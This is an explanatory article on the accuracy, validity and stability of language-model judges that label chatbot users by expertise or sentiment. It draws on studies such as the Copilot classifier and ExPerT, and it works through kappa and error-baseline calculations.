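# Using language models to label users by expertise, sentiment and similar traits: accuracy, prompt sensitivity and the risks of tailoring answers

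## What a prompted user-trait classifier is and what it is used for

A prompted user-trait classifier is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that takes a person's writing and labels that person according to written instructions. The label names a trait such as expertise in a topic, sentiment, education or age group. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. Companies and academics run judges over large collections of chatbot conversations to learn who uses chatbots and for what. Some systems also pass the label to the chatbot, so that a novice and an expert get different answers to the same question.

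To build an older text classifier, a developer collected thousands of texts that people had already labeled and trained a program until its outputs matched their labels. The developer of a judge instead writes a prompt containing the user's messages, a definition of each permitted label, and an output format, such as one word, a number, or a label between two tags. The model replies with a label, which an ordinary script extracts and stores. This is usually called zero-shot prompting. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of worked examples to the prompt but still leaves the model unchanged. The definitions serve as a codebook, the written instructions that social scientists give to human labelers, and the developer can change the classifier by editing a paragraph of English. But because nobody has fitted the judge to known answers, nothing in its construction guarantees that a user it labels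 "expert" has expertise.

Judges are also used for many other tasks, most often grading other models' answers. Following an earlier survey, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge as a function that takes an item, a set of criteria, a mode of comparison (single items, pairs or lists) and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a result and, if the developer wants them, an explanation and feedback. A user-trait judge usually takes the simplest form, labeling one user's text at a time without a reference answer and returning only the label.

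### The Copilot classifier

In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) built a judge of this kind and applied it to 25,033 conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. They began with a random sample from June 2024 and kept conversations that were mainly in English and had at least two turns from both the user and the chatbot, so that the judge had enough text to assess. They then selected conversations in ten domains where expertise is meaningful, such as programming, finance and biology, and left out topics like travel. Creative writing and programming account for just over half of the final set.

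Palta and colleagues used a short prompt to have the model determine a user's expertise in the topic of a conversation from the user's sentences. The prompt lists five levels from lowest to highest, defines each in a paragraph, and requires the model to answer with exactly one of them, in English, between a pair of XML tags. They used the same template for every domain and ran it once on GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word. Three of them checked a sample of the labels by hand on a coarser scale.

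They used three versions of the prompt, which yield three labels per conversation:

- **User expertise**: the judge sees only the user's messages and labels the user.
- **Agent expertise**: the judge sees only the assistant's replies and labels the assistant.
- **Gauged user expertise**: the judge again sees only the assistant's replies, but has to infer the level of the user who received them.

The gauged label, the least obvious of these, is the level at which the assistant pitched its replies, regardless of what the user's own messages suggest. The table gives brief definitions and the percentage of conversations at each level.

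| Level | Definition in the prompt, shortened | User | Gauged user | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Little or no familiarity; vague or general questions, or ones that rest on wrong assumptions | 63.9 | 25.7 | 17.3 |
| Beginner | Little prior knowledge; basic questions that a definition, example or fact can answer | 12.6 | 14.7 | 3.7 |
| Intermediate | Some basic knowledge; knows some terms but not how to apply them in new situations | 16.7 | 37.2 | 1.7 |
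| Proficient | Applies concepts to different problems, compares methods, gives evidence for conclusions | 5.2 | 21.3 | 34.9 |
| Expert | Deep and comprehensive understanding; specialized terms, accurate facts, authoritative sources | 1.6 | 1.1 | 42.4 |

The judge labeled 63.9% of users Novice and 1.6%, about 400 conversations, Expert. It rated the user lower than the assistant in 80.1% of conversations. The gauged level was above the user's own level in 57.4% of conversations and below it in 4.23%. Palta and colleagues then related such gaps to estimates of user satisfaction.

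These figures count conversations, so a person who opened ten could be counted ten times. A single product wrote all the replies in the assistant column, yet the judge called it a novice in about one conversation in six and an expert in more than two in five. A chatbot's knowledge does vary by topic, but a spread that wide suggests that the label describes a stretch of text at least as much as whoever produced it. The same is presumably true of the users' labels. Palta and colleagues also ran the classifier on 6,400 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and found a similar distribution, which they took as evidence that the classifier generalizes. The similarity is weak evidence that the labels are right, since a judge that leans toward Novice would lean the same way on both collections.

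### Measuring a population and tailoring an answer

The Copilot study used its labels to describe a population, and most large studies of chatbot use do something similar. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, ran an automated classifier over a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations and found that the share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70%. Anthropic (2026) has its model Claude answer set questions about anonymized transcripts for its Economic Index, a recurring report on AI use, including how many years of schooling a person would need to understand the user's prompt. Anthropic estimates from the answers that Claude speeds up tasks ninefold when the prompt requires a high school education and twelvefold when it requires a college degree. The label describes the prompt, but it becomes a user trait when Anthropic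 takes the close match between the education levels of prompts and answers as a sign that countries with more educated populations may be better placed to benefit from AI.

When a classifier is used to estimate the percentage of users with a trait, errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose that 640 of 1,000 users are novices, and that the classifier misses 60 of them but wrongly labels 60 other people as novices. It reports the correct total of 640, even though it has mislabeled 120 people. If the errors do not balance, a researcher can still compare a sample of the classifier's labels with true labels (a self-report, a test score or a human reader's verdict), estimate how often it errs in each direction, and correct the total.

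*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a judge with 95% accuracy can bias a result by an arbitrary amount if its errors correlate with the variables under study. For example, a judge that mistook unidiomatic English for ignorance might estimate the overall share of novices fairly accurately but still produce a spurious expertise gap between countries.

Tailoring means changing an answer because of a trait attributed to the user. *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) tailors answers to expertise, using the five levels of the Copilot classifier. The system records a query and the user's typing rhythm, including pauses and backspaces. A judge receives both, along with ten worked examples, and returns a level from Novice to Expert. A second prompt gives that level to the model that writes the answer, with guidance on the appropriate detail, terminology and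 conceptual difficulty. The system repeats the inference for every query because a person's expertise may vary within a subject. To develop and test the system, Park and colleagues collected 1,270 queries from 40 students. The students rated their own expertise for each query, choosing Novice for 651 and Expert for 45.

When the labels are used to tailor answers, opposite errors do not cancel out. A chemist labeled as a novice gets an answer with too little detail, even if a novice elsewhere is labeled as a chemist. In the example of the 1,000 users, the population estimate was perfect, but 120 people would have received an answer meant for a different kind of user. The same classifier can therefore be good enough for measuring a population but not for tailoring answers, and a single accuracy figure does not show which uses it is fit for.

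### Validity and stability

How far anyone can trust a label depends on its validity and stability. A label is valid if it measures the trait it is named after, and stable if the same text gets the same label when the run, prompt wording, output format or model changes in ways that should not matter. Social scientists have long drawn this distinction for questionnaires and tests, usually calling the two properties validity and reliability. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, systematic error, which pushes scores in a consistent direction, reduces validity, while random error, which scatters scores from one application to the next, reduces reliability.

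A language model judge can label a user consistently and still be wrong. For example, a pharmacist might type "max daily ibuprofen?" between two customers. The question shows no knowledge, so the judge labels the writer a novice, and does so again the next day and after someone rewords the prompt. Park and colleagues point out that experts may simplify a question to save time and novices may borrow technical terms they do not fully understand. Running the judge a hundred times and taking the majority label would not correct the mistake, because repetition averages out only random error.

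Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, found the same pattern in real data. They used 348 submissions to the European Commission's consultation on regulating AI, whose writers had also answered survey questions about their concerns. A Qwen3.5 model scored each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights and the importance of explainability. The scores were almost identical across five runs, with intraclass correlations (a measure of agreement between numerical scores, where 1 is perfect) above 0.99. But their correlation with the writers' own survey answers was only 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explainability and 0.18 for rights. This is partly because the model scored how prominently a text voiced a concern, while the survey measured how strongly respondents said they held it, and organizations write to a regulator with an audience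 in mind. Even so, the scores cannot replace the survey answers.

A judge can also be stable because it misses changes that matter. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict must stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the quality being judged, and must change when a minimal edit alters that quality. A program that answered "Novice" to every text would always meet the first condition but never the second. The judges tested in the paper scored 0.945 on the first condition and only 0.319 on the second.

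### Kappa

Raw agreement flatters a program like that. If the Copilot labels were the truth, a program that always answered "Novice" would agree with them 63.9% of the time. Kappa, the usual remedy, is agreement between labelers corrected for chance. For two labelers the standard version is Cohen's kappa, which Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, give as:

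κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, the share of texts on which the two labelers match. Pe is the agreement expected by chance. It is calculated by multiplying the rates at which the two labelers use each label, then adding up the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. The always-Novice program gets 0 because its observed agreement and its chance agreement are both 0.639.

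Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) give a medical example in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*. Two obstetricians each classified 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal and agreed on 17, so the observed agreement (Po) is 0.85. One called 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so the agreement expected by chance (Pe) is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69.

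Kappa's correction for chance agreement is largest when one label dominates, as it does among chatbot users. Two judges that assigned labels at random in the proportions of the Copilot distribution would agree on about 46% of users. If they agreed on 80%, kappa would be 0.63. With five equally common labels, the same 80% would give 0.75. A kappa value therefore means little without the label distribution. Ordinary kappa also treats confusing Novice with Expert as no worse than confusing Novice with Beginner, so for ordered levels a weighted version that penalizes distant errors more is often better.

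Fleiss' kappa extends the formula to any fixed number of labelers, or to repeated runs of one judge. Agreement on each text is the share of labeler pairs that chose the same label. If J labelers rate the text and x of them choose a given label, that share is the sum of x(x − 1) over all labels, divided by J(J − 1). Five runs that split four to one yield six matching pairs out of ten, or 0.6. Po is the average of these shares over all texts. Pe is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all assignments. Because Pe pools all labelers' rates, the result for two labelers can differ slightly from Cohen's kappa. For the obstetricians, it is 0.68. Pooling suits repeated runs because there is no reason to treat the first run differently from the second.

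Kappa measures a judge's stability when it compares two runs or two wordings of the prompt, and its accuracy when it compares the judge's labels with true labels. Accuracy bears on validity only to the extent that the true labels are themselves correct. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) reports two statistics for a judge that sorted conversations by domain of use. Fleiss' kappa was 0.605 for two human reviewers and the judge together, and kappa was 0.743 for the judge against the reviewers' consensus. High agreement among models alone is easier to get and less informative. In *How Do I ...?* (2026), 11 language models and three human experts sorted questions that students put to a chatbot. Fleiss' kappa was 0.532 among the models and 0.472 among the experts on the same questions, but the labels on which the models converged differed from the experts' readings.

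## Defining the trait and choosing what counts as the true label

Researchers have to decide where the true labels come from before they can measure a judge's accuracy. This is easy for a trait like age group, which has one right answer that the user knows, but harder for expertise and sentiment. Researchers have used at least five different things as the true label of expertise, and these do not always identify the same people as experts.

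### Candidates for the true label of expertise

The easiest option for the true label is self-report, which Park and colleagues collected for every query. A self-rating measures how much people believe they know, which depends partly on whom they compare themselves with.

A test measures knowledge more directly, though only the knowledge its questions cover. *RecQuest* (Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog, 2025) tested 515 people who were about to choose a product with a chatbot's help. For each of five product types, including laptops and running shoes, ChatGPT drafted 30 factual statements and human specialists checked them. Participants rated each statement on a scale from definitely true to definitely false, with "I don't know" in the middle.

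Companies often already know a user's job role and can use it to estimate expertise. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, a study of an Adobe software assistant. They asked specialists what a typical person in each role would know about each area of the product, then assigned each participant the expertise levels for their role and experience. These labels describe an average person in the job, and the researchers acknowledge that two people with the same title and experience may know quite different things.

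A human reader's impression can also serve as the true label. To check the Copilot classifier, three of its developers each read 50 conversations and labeled both the user and the assistant. Palta and colleagues used three levels for this check because their readers found it very hard to tell five apart. Such readers have only the same text as the judge, so agreement shows that the judge labels text roughly as a person would, but both could be wrong about the writer. Some developers build the reader's impression into the judge itself, so that it measures how expert someone sounds. For example, a prompt in *Towards Conversational Development Environments* (2025) has the model look for goodwill, metaphors, fluency and well-organized information, citing psychological research on what makes a message seem expert.

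Finally, the true label can be based on later success at the task. In RecQuest, each participant read a short story about a need, such as photographing birds on rough trails, and had to find the one product that fitted it. Success is closer to what people want expertise for, but it also depends on effort, luck, the chatbot and the difficulty of the task. Across the five product types, the share of participants who found the right product ranged from 29% to 68%.

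RecQuest is useful because it has three of these measures for the same people. Self-ratings and test scores correlated only weakly. People in the top fifth of test scores found the right product 40.4% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the bottom fifth. Grouping people by self-rating reversed the order, with self-described novices succeeding 44.4% of the time and self-described experts 36.4%. Kostric and colleagues attribute this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves, and use the test score as their true label.

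The weak correlation is a good reason to distrust these self-ratings. The success rates are a poorer reason, because the difference of 4.5 points between high and low scorers could easily be due to chance. A fifth of 515 people is about 100, so that difference has a standard error of nearly 7 points.

Park and colleagues found much better agreement between students' self-ratings and their scores on a nine-question quiz in each subject. Those who called themselves novices averaged between 5.1 and 5.8, depending on the subject, while those who called themselves proficient or expert averaged above 7. One likely reason is that the students were majoring in chemistry, computing or business and worked on all three subjects, so most could tell which one was theirs, a guide that people rating their knowledge of smartwatches don't have. The quiz also came after the students had spent 25 minutes researching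 each topic with a chatbot, so it partly measured what they had just learned.

The right choice of true label depends on how the label will be used. A company that wants to report how much its users know needs something like a test. If it only wants to give explanations at a comfortable level, self-report may work better, since someone who feels like a novice will probably want the longer explanation regardless of how they would do on a test.

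### Expertise belongs to a person and a question

None of the five candidates specifies what subject the expertise is in. *Clarify User Expertise* (Cao and Huang, 2026) defines expertise relative to both the user and the query. In its example, a doctoral student in computer science may be a novice on a question about quantum mechanics, while a physics graduate student may be proficient. The level can also change within minutes. The students in Park and colleagues' study raised their self-ratings during a session as a topic became familiar, and lowered them when they ran into a concept they did not know.

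The true label therefore has to cover the same unit as the judge's label. A job role stays with a person for years, a test covers one subject on one day, and a self-rating can apply to a single query. If a developer checks a judge that labels single queries against job roles, even a perfect judge will seem to be wrong whenever a senior engineer asks about a part of the product she has never used. The Adobe assistant reduces this problem by storing a separate level for each area of the product. The Copilot classifier gives one label to a whole conversation, which hides any learning during it.

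A single query may also contain too little evidence for any label. Cao and Huang gave GPT-4o questions from two exam collections and asked it to label the user's expertise, with "Unknown" as a sixth option beside five levels. No particular user had asked these questions, so "Unknown" was the only defensible answer. Given a plain prompt, the model chose it 28% of the time on one collection and 82.8% on the other. The Copilot prompt has no such option, so a judge using it must assign a level even to uninformative messages. Under the prompt's definitions, that level will often be Novice.

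### The Dreyfus stages

Cao and Huang took their levels from a model of skill acquisition that the brothers Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus proposed in 1980. It has five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. Cao and Huang distinguish them by five aspects of how a person thinks and acts:

| Aspect | Toward the novice end | Toward the expert end |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows facts | Knows intuitively how to do things |
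| What the person relies on | Rules that ignore context | Patterns learned from experience |
| Attention | Easily overwhelmed | Sees what matters without trying |
| Decisions | Step-by-step analysis | Immediate, intuitive response |
| Commitment | Detached, follows the rules | Invested, feels responsible for the outcome |

The stages describe somebody exercising a skill, such as a nurse on a ward or a pilot in the air, and very little of this is visible in a typed question. To address this, Cao and Huang have the chatbot question the user before answering, which took 1.2 turns on average. In their test, they assigned each human participant a level, supplied a list of concepts that someone at that level would know, and asked the participant to play the part. This weakens the test because the true label was the assigned level, not the participant's own expertise, and people playing novices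 may well be easier to recognize than real novices.

The Copilot levels have similar names, but Palta and colleagues defined them mostly by what a person at each level writes. This suits a judge that sees only text, but the definitions fit some kinds of writing better than others. The prompt describes experts as stating facts and citing authoritative sources. People asking a chatbot a question seldom do either, whereas the chatbot's answers constantly do both. The judge labeled 1.6% of users and 42.4% of assistants Expert, and this definition may explain part of the gap. Neighboring levels also overlap. Beginners and intermediates both ask "general questions", which may be one reason the human readers struggled with five levels.

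### A reversed ranking at Adobe

Li, Zhang and colleagues wanted Adobe's assistant to work out a user's expertise level without asking. They reduced the Copilot prompt to three levels, Novice (0), Intermediate (1) and Expert (2), and used its old definition of Proficient for Expert. They first tested the language model judge on 1,198 earlier queries, 781 from intermediate users and 417 from experts.

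The judge correctly scored experts higher than intermediates, with averages of 0.528 and 0.431, a small but statistically significant difference. Experts also wrote longer sentences and used nearly twice as many terms from the product's official dictionary. The researchers reasoned that novices would score lower still on all these measures. But the judge still rated experts very low. An average of 0.528 on this scale is possible only if it labeled at least 47% of the experts' queries Novice.

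The second set of queries came from a user study designed mainly to compare tailored answers with ordinary ones. Participants answered two sets of eight questions from certification exams for the product, with ten minutes for each set and the assistant open beside the exam. Their instructions were to ask the assistant about anything they were unsure of and to avoid copying the exam questions. Three experts never used the assistant, leaving queries from five novices, four intermediates and four experts.

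This time the novices came out on top:

| | Earlier queries | Exam study |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | none in the data | 0.670 |
| Intermediates | 0.431 | 0.312 |
| Experts | 0.528 | 0.439 |

Novices often pasted in the exam question, despite the instructions. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the novices did not know enough to break the problem down. Certification questions are long and full of product terms, so the novices' queries were about twice as long as the experts' and contained more jargon (1.97 terms versus 1.22). Experts mostly used the assistant to check an answer they already had, which takes only a short question.

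With only 13 participants, the exact averages mean little. Five people wrote all the novice queries, and one or two who often pasted in exam questions could have raised the whole group's average. Copying doesn't fully explain the scores, because the intermediates' queries resembled the exam questions almost as closely as the novices' did, yet the intermediates scored lowest. But copying can clearly mislead a judge, because the judge sees only the text and whoever wrote the exam wrote part of it. The researchers point out that an assistant relying on the judge would have given novices terse answers full of jargon.

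Expertise leaves traces in what people write. A language model counted an average of 9.01 mentions of specific product features per conversation for high scorers in RecQuest and 6.80 for low scorers. But the high scorers also wrote more in general. Features made up 62.6% of the needs expressed by high scorers and 59.8% of those expressed by low scorers, with intended uses making up the rest. Kostric and colleagues caution that wordiness, command of the language and personality also affect these traces.

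A developer can add a warning about borrowed language to the judge's prompt. Park and colleagues used a prompt stating that a novice may have copied technical terms from class notes and that such terms alone are weak evidence. They had disabled copying and pasting in the chat window, so their study could not show how well the warning works on pasted text. Real users often paste text, and pasting disrupted the ranking at Adobe.

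### Tone, feeling and satisfaction

Sentiment has a similar problem because the word can refer to at least three things. Suppose a user writes, "FINALLY. This stupid macro runs." The tone is angry, but the user is probably relieved, and is satisfied with the assistant that fixed the macro. A judge asked only for "the user's sentiment" could justify answering either positive or negative.

*Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) makes some of these distinctions for social media posts. Experiencing an emotion is private, and expressing it is an attempt to share it. A reader then perceives some emotion in the post and may feel another one in response. Most emotion datasets are meant to capture what the writer expressed, but researchers commonly get the labels from outside readers, who are cheap to recruit in large numbers.

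*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests how well outside readers identify the emotions writers express. The researchers collected 729 posts from 123 American social media users, who marked every emotion they believed each of their posts expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six human readers and five language models then labeled the same posts. Three of the human readers shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these.

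Agreement with the authors was poor, with kappa ranging from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The researchers also computed F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) with recall (the share of right labels that the reader found). The models scored 0.40, readers similar to the author 0.32, and other readers 0.28. The models and the similar readers both had a precision of 0.38, but the models found half of the emotions that authors had marked, while the similar readers found only 29%. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may do better. A developer who had used the human readers' labels as the true ones would have counted some of the models' labels as errors even though they matched the author's.

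People in this study reported what they thought their own posts expressed, not what they had felt, and some of the posts were up to a year old. Inferring feelings from posts adds another source of error, because people hide feelings, exaggerate them or write about something else.

Outside readers also err in a consistent direction. *CAREBench* (2026) contains 1,000 accounts of emotional events whose writers labeled their own emotions. For half of the accounts, five outside readers per account also labeled the writer's emotions. The readers assigned fewer emotions than the writers did and rated the negative ones as slightly less intense. A company that calibrated its judge on outside readers' labels might underestimate how upset its users are, and adding more readers would not remove this shared bias.

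Satisfaction with the assistant is also different from frustration during a task. After each task, Park and colleagues asked their students how stressed, discouraged or annoyed they had felt. Novices averaged 7.8 on a scale from 0 to 20, and the most expert group averaged 3.1. But when the students rated the chatbot's helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 7, every group averaged between 5.8 and 6.4. Many of the novices were evidently struggling with the subject but had little complaint about the chatbot. A judge that treated their frustration as dissatisfaction with the chatbot would have mislabelled them.

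The true label for satisfaction can be the user's own rating, which that study collected for each answer. In the Copilot study, a language model instead scored satisfaction from signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction in the conversation. Palta and colleagues used the same model to label expertise, so some of the association between expertise and satisfaction may come from how the model labels text, for example if it tends to score well-written messages higher on both.

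### The cost of an incomplete definition

A developer who has settled on one of these meanings still has to write it into the prompt. Halterman and Keith (2026), in *What is a protest anyway?*, argue that language models make this step dangerously easy to skip. A model given a vague instruction still returns a plausible label for every text, whereas human labelers ask for clarification.

Halterman and Keith use the example of classifying news reports about protests. The loosest definition is the word itself, as in "Classify as protest: yes/no". A dictionary definition is a little better. Most social science needs what they call a stipulative definition, which is written for a particular study and specifies what to include and exclude. They compared four established codebooks and found four different concepts of protest. One counts only peaceful gatherings of at least three people, another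 includes riots, and a third sets no minimum size. A report that angry youths had smashed shop windows would count as a protest under only some of these definitions. None of the four is wrong, because each serves a different purpose.

Halterman and Keith distinguish operationalization errors, which are mistakes in applying a definition, from conceptualization errors, which are gaps in the definition itself. A better model makes fewer operationalization errors, but their simulation shows why it does not fix conceptualization errors.

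Halterman and Keith simulated a study of how peaceful protest affects some outcome, such as the opposition's share of the vote. In the simulation, a peaceful protest raises the outcome by 1 unit and a violent event lowers it by 5. A complete codebook excludes violent events, while an incomplete one does not mention violence, so labelers count violent events as protests. Each run has 10,000 documents with model labels. Human experts also labeled 1,000 of them, and a standard statistical method uses the human labels to correct for the model's mistakes. Halterman and Keith ran the simulation 250 times for each setting.

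With the complete codebook, the corrected estimates centered on the true effect no matter how many mistakes the model made, and a more accurate model only narrowed their spread. With the incomplete codebook, the estimates stayed wrong even as the model's error rate approached zero, because the human experts had followed the same faulty codebook and their labels could not be used to correct its errors.

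The size of the error follows from the numbers in the simulation. Peaceful protests make up about 14.45% of the documents and violent events 5%, so the incomplete codebook labels 19.45% as protests. The average effect in that mixed group is

(14.45 × 1 − 5 × 5) / 19.45 ≈ −0.54

The true effect is +1, so the researcher would conclude that peaceful protest hurts the opposition when it actually helps. Halterman and Keith chose a large effect for violence, and a weaker one would bias the estimate less. But a definition that omits a distinction will bias the result whenever that distinction also affects the outcome.

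Pasted text could easily be such a distinction for user expertise. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether experts are more satisfied with a chatbot, and the codebook does not mention pasting. If novices paste more often than experts do, as they did at Adobe, the group labeled "expert" will contain many novices, and the analyst will count their satisfaction as that of experts.

Halterman and Keith propose two tests of whether a codebook is complete enough. The codebook should cover every aspect that specialists in the field consider relevant, and two experts who label independently using only the codebook should agree almost perfectly. The five Copilot levels would probably fail the second test, because human readers had trouble with them.

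Both tests assume that a complete codebook gives every text one right label. That assumption fits protests better than expertise. Two readers could agree that a pasted exam question sounds like an expert wrote it, and both be wrong about the user who pasted it. Their agreement would show that the definition is clear, but showing that the label fits the person requires evidence from outside the text, such as a self-report or a test.

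A codebook for user expertise should at least specify whether pasted text and fluent English count as evidence, what to do when someone asks on another person's behalf, and when the judge should answer "Unknown". The Copilot prompt covers none of these. Each added rule makes the prompt longer, and Halterman and Keith note that models have more trouble with long prompts, so developers have to check that the judge follows the new rules.

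## Measuring accuracy against the true labels

A developer who has a codebook and a source of true labels can measure the judge's accuracy the way they would test any classifier, by running it on users whose labels are known and counting the mistakes. Published checks of user-trait judges tend to skip a step or two, and some results look quite different when the missing step is added.

### From a labeled sample to an error rate

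The test sample must be separate from the texts that the developer used to write the prompt. Developers usually improve a prompt by running it on some examples, reading the mistakes and adding rules to prevent them. After several rounds, the prompt fits those examples better than it will fit new ones. Choosing among models or settings has the same effect. To avoid this, developers can set aside a sample at the start, drawn from the population that the judge will label, and run only the final prompt on it.

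The results go into a confusion matrix, a table that counts which labels the judge gave at each true level. This one is invented and covers 200 users:

| True level | Judge says Novice | Judge says Intermediate | Judge says Expert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 126 | 12 | 2 | 140 |
| Intermediate | 20 | 16 | 4 | 40 |
| Expert | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 |

The judge is right about 148 of the 200 users, or 74%. A trivial baseline that ignores the text and always answers "Novice" would be right 70% of the time, so the judge gains only four percentage points by reading what people wrote. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.38.

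The rows show the recall for each level. The judge correctly labels 90% of the novices but only 30% of the experts, which would be a serious problem for tailoring. The Expert column shows the precision of that label, which is 50%, since six of the 12 users labeled as experts are experts.

Accuracy, like ordinary kappa, ignores how far off a mistake is. If the levels are ordered, the developer can number them and average the distance between the judge's label and the true one, which gives the mean absolute error. In the example, 42 users are one level off and 10 are two levels off, so the error is (42 + 2 × 10) / 200 = 0.31. The mean squared error, here 0.41, squares each distance before averaging, so large misses count more.

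Always guessing "Novice" gives a mean absolute error of 0.40 and a mean squared error of 0.60 here. The hardest constant guess to beat is the median level for mean absolute error and the average level for mean squared error.

Measuring accuracy on rare levels takes a large sample. The judge found 6 of 20 experts, but with so few experts, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. In the Copilot data, the judge labeled 1.6% of users Expert, so 200 random conversations would contain about three with that label. A developer can measure precision well by sampling more of the rare labels and then weighting the results back to their real proportions. Estimating recall also requires reading many conversations labeled Novice, because the experts whom the judge mistakes for novices are scattered among them.

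The developer should then repeat the table for each group that matters, such as native and non-native writers of English, because the judge can be useless for one group even when its overall results are good. The developer must also recalculate the baseline for each group, since the proportion of novices may differ.

If the true labels come from human readers, at least two should label the same texts independently. Their agreement indicates how much accuracy to expect from the judge. According to a commentary on the ChatGPT study by Chatterji and colleagues, human readers of 149 public conversations reached a kappa of 0.46 on the topic and only 0.13 on the quality of the interaction. If readers agree that little, a low score for the judge barely helps to show whether the judge, the readers or the definition is at fault.

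### The human check of the Copilot classifier

Palta and colleagues checked the Copilot classifier against a small set of human labels. Their three readers produced 150 user labels and 150 assistant labels, each Beginner, Intermediate or Expert. These labels agreed with the output of a three-level version of the classifier at a rate of 70% or more in all cases.

They did not report kappa, but a rough calculation is possible with two assumptions. The first is that the three-level version merges Novice with Beginner and Proficient with Expert. The second is that the human readers and the judge both used the merged levels in the same proportions as the judge did in the full dataset. The user labels then split into 76.5%, 16.7% and 6.8%, and the agreement expected by chance is

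0.765² + 0.167² + 0.068² ≈ 0.6177

With 70% observed agreement, kappa is

(0.70 − 0.6177) / (1 − 0.6177) ≈ 0.22

Under the same assumptions, a program that put every user in the lowest level would agree with the readers 76.5% of the time, so 70% agreement would be worse than a constant guess. But the published figure is a minimum, and the true agreement may have been higher. Kappa would be 0.48 at 80% agreement and 0.74 at 90%. The human readers may also have used the levels in quite different proportions from those assumed, which would change the agreement expected by chance. Given this check, the classifier could be anywhere from poor to good.

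The check also appears to have used only one reader per conversation, so it can't show how often two readers would agree. In a random sample of 150 conversations, only about ten users would belong to the merged top level and two or three to the original Expert level, too few to estimate how well the judge recognizes either group. The readers checked a three-level version of the labels, so the five-level labels that the study reports remain untested.

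### ExPerT and the constant guess

Park and colleagues came closer to a proper test of the five-level prompt when they compared several methods of inferring expertise for their ExPerT system. They numbered the levels from 1 (Novice) to 5 (Expert) and calculated, for each query, how far each method's label was from the student's self-rating.

One of the methods was a judge modeled on the Copilot classifier. It used the same prompt template, ran on GPT-4.1, and labeled all of a student's queries on one task together. Its mean absolute error was 1.307, so its labels were off by more than one level on average. Most of its labels were Intermediate, although the students had called themselves novices for just over half of their queries. One likely reason is that each student worked from a printed task sheet full of terms such as "non-controlling interests", which they could type into the chat without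 understanding. The problem with exam questions at Adobe was similar.

The other earlier methods did little better. One judge received the query along with the student's age, major, languages and similar details. Two systems built up a picture of the student from earlier dialogue, one by fine-tuning a small model and one by repeatedly revising a written profile. Park and colleagues included a random guess for comparison but not a constant one. The self-ratings make it easy to add. There were 651 queries from self-described novices, 245 from beginners, 209 from intermediates, 120 from proficient users and 45 from experts. If a program always answers "Novice", its mean absolute error is

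(0 × 651 + 1 × 245 + 2 × 209 + 3 × 120 + 4 × 45) / 1,270 ≈ 0.95

The table adds this result and the one for "Beginner" to the published figures.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess, as published | 1.600 | 4.000 |
| Profile revised after earlier sessions | 1.353 | 2.633 |
| Judge modeled on the Copilot classifier | 1.307 | 2.406 |
| Query plus personal details | 1.251 | 2.341 |
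| Small model fine-tuned on earlier dialogue | 1.162 | 1.885 |
| Always "Beginner" (calculated here) | 0.97 | 1.37 |
| Always "Novice" (calculated here) | 0.95 | 2.27 |
| Typing data, with ten examples from the same student | 0.790 | 1.600 |
| Query text, with ten examples from the same student | 0.488 | 0.858 |
| ExPerT: text and typing data, with ten examples | 0.398 | 0.698 |

Always answering "Novice" gives a lower mean absolute error than every earlier method, and always answering "Beginner" beats them all on both measures. The published error for random guessing is slightly too low because it assumes that the five levels are equally common. On the actual distribution of ratings, the error would be about 1.70.

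The comparison is not exact, because the methods may not have been scored on the same queries. In particular, Park and colleagues scored the Copilot-style judge on whole sessions, after combining a student's self-ratings for each task into one. If they averaged the ratings, the figure for "Novice" would stay close to 0.95, because a guess at the bottom of the scale is never too high, so its errors don't cancel out. Another way of combining the ratings could shift the figure somewhat, but a slightly different set of queries is unlikely to close the gap between 0.95 and 1.307.

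Park and colleagues report that ExPerT cut the error by 65.7% compared with the best earlier method. Compared with always answering "Novice", the reduction is about 58%, which is still large. This second comparison changes the assessment of the earlier methods more. They look mediocre compared with random guessing, but they do worse than always answering "Novice".

The baseline also varies by subject. Always answering "Novice" gives an error of 0.72 for the business queries, 0.92 for chemistry and 1.22 for computer science, where more students rated themselves highly. A judge with an error of 0.9 in each subject would therefore beat the baseline in computer science but do worse than it in business.

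ExPerT's accuracy varies by level. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86 for novices, between 0.54 and 0.62 for the three middle levels, and 0.43 for experts. The expert score has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.27 to 0.57, because there were only 45 expert queries. The unweighted average over the five levels was 0.61, while always guessing "Novice" would score 0.14. This average is a useful supplement to the mean absolute error because a program that ignores the rare levels cannot score well on it.

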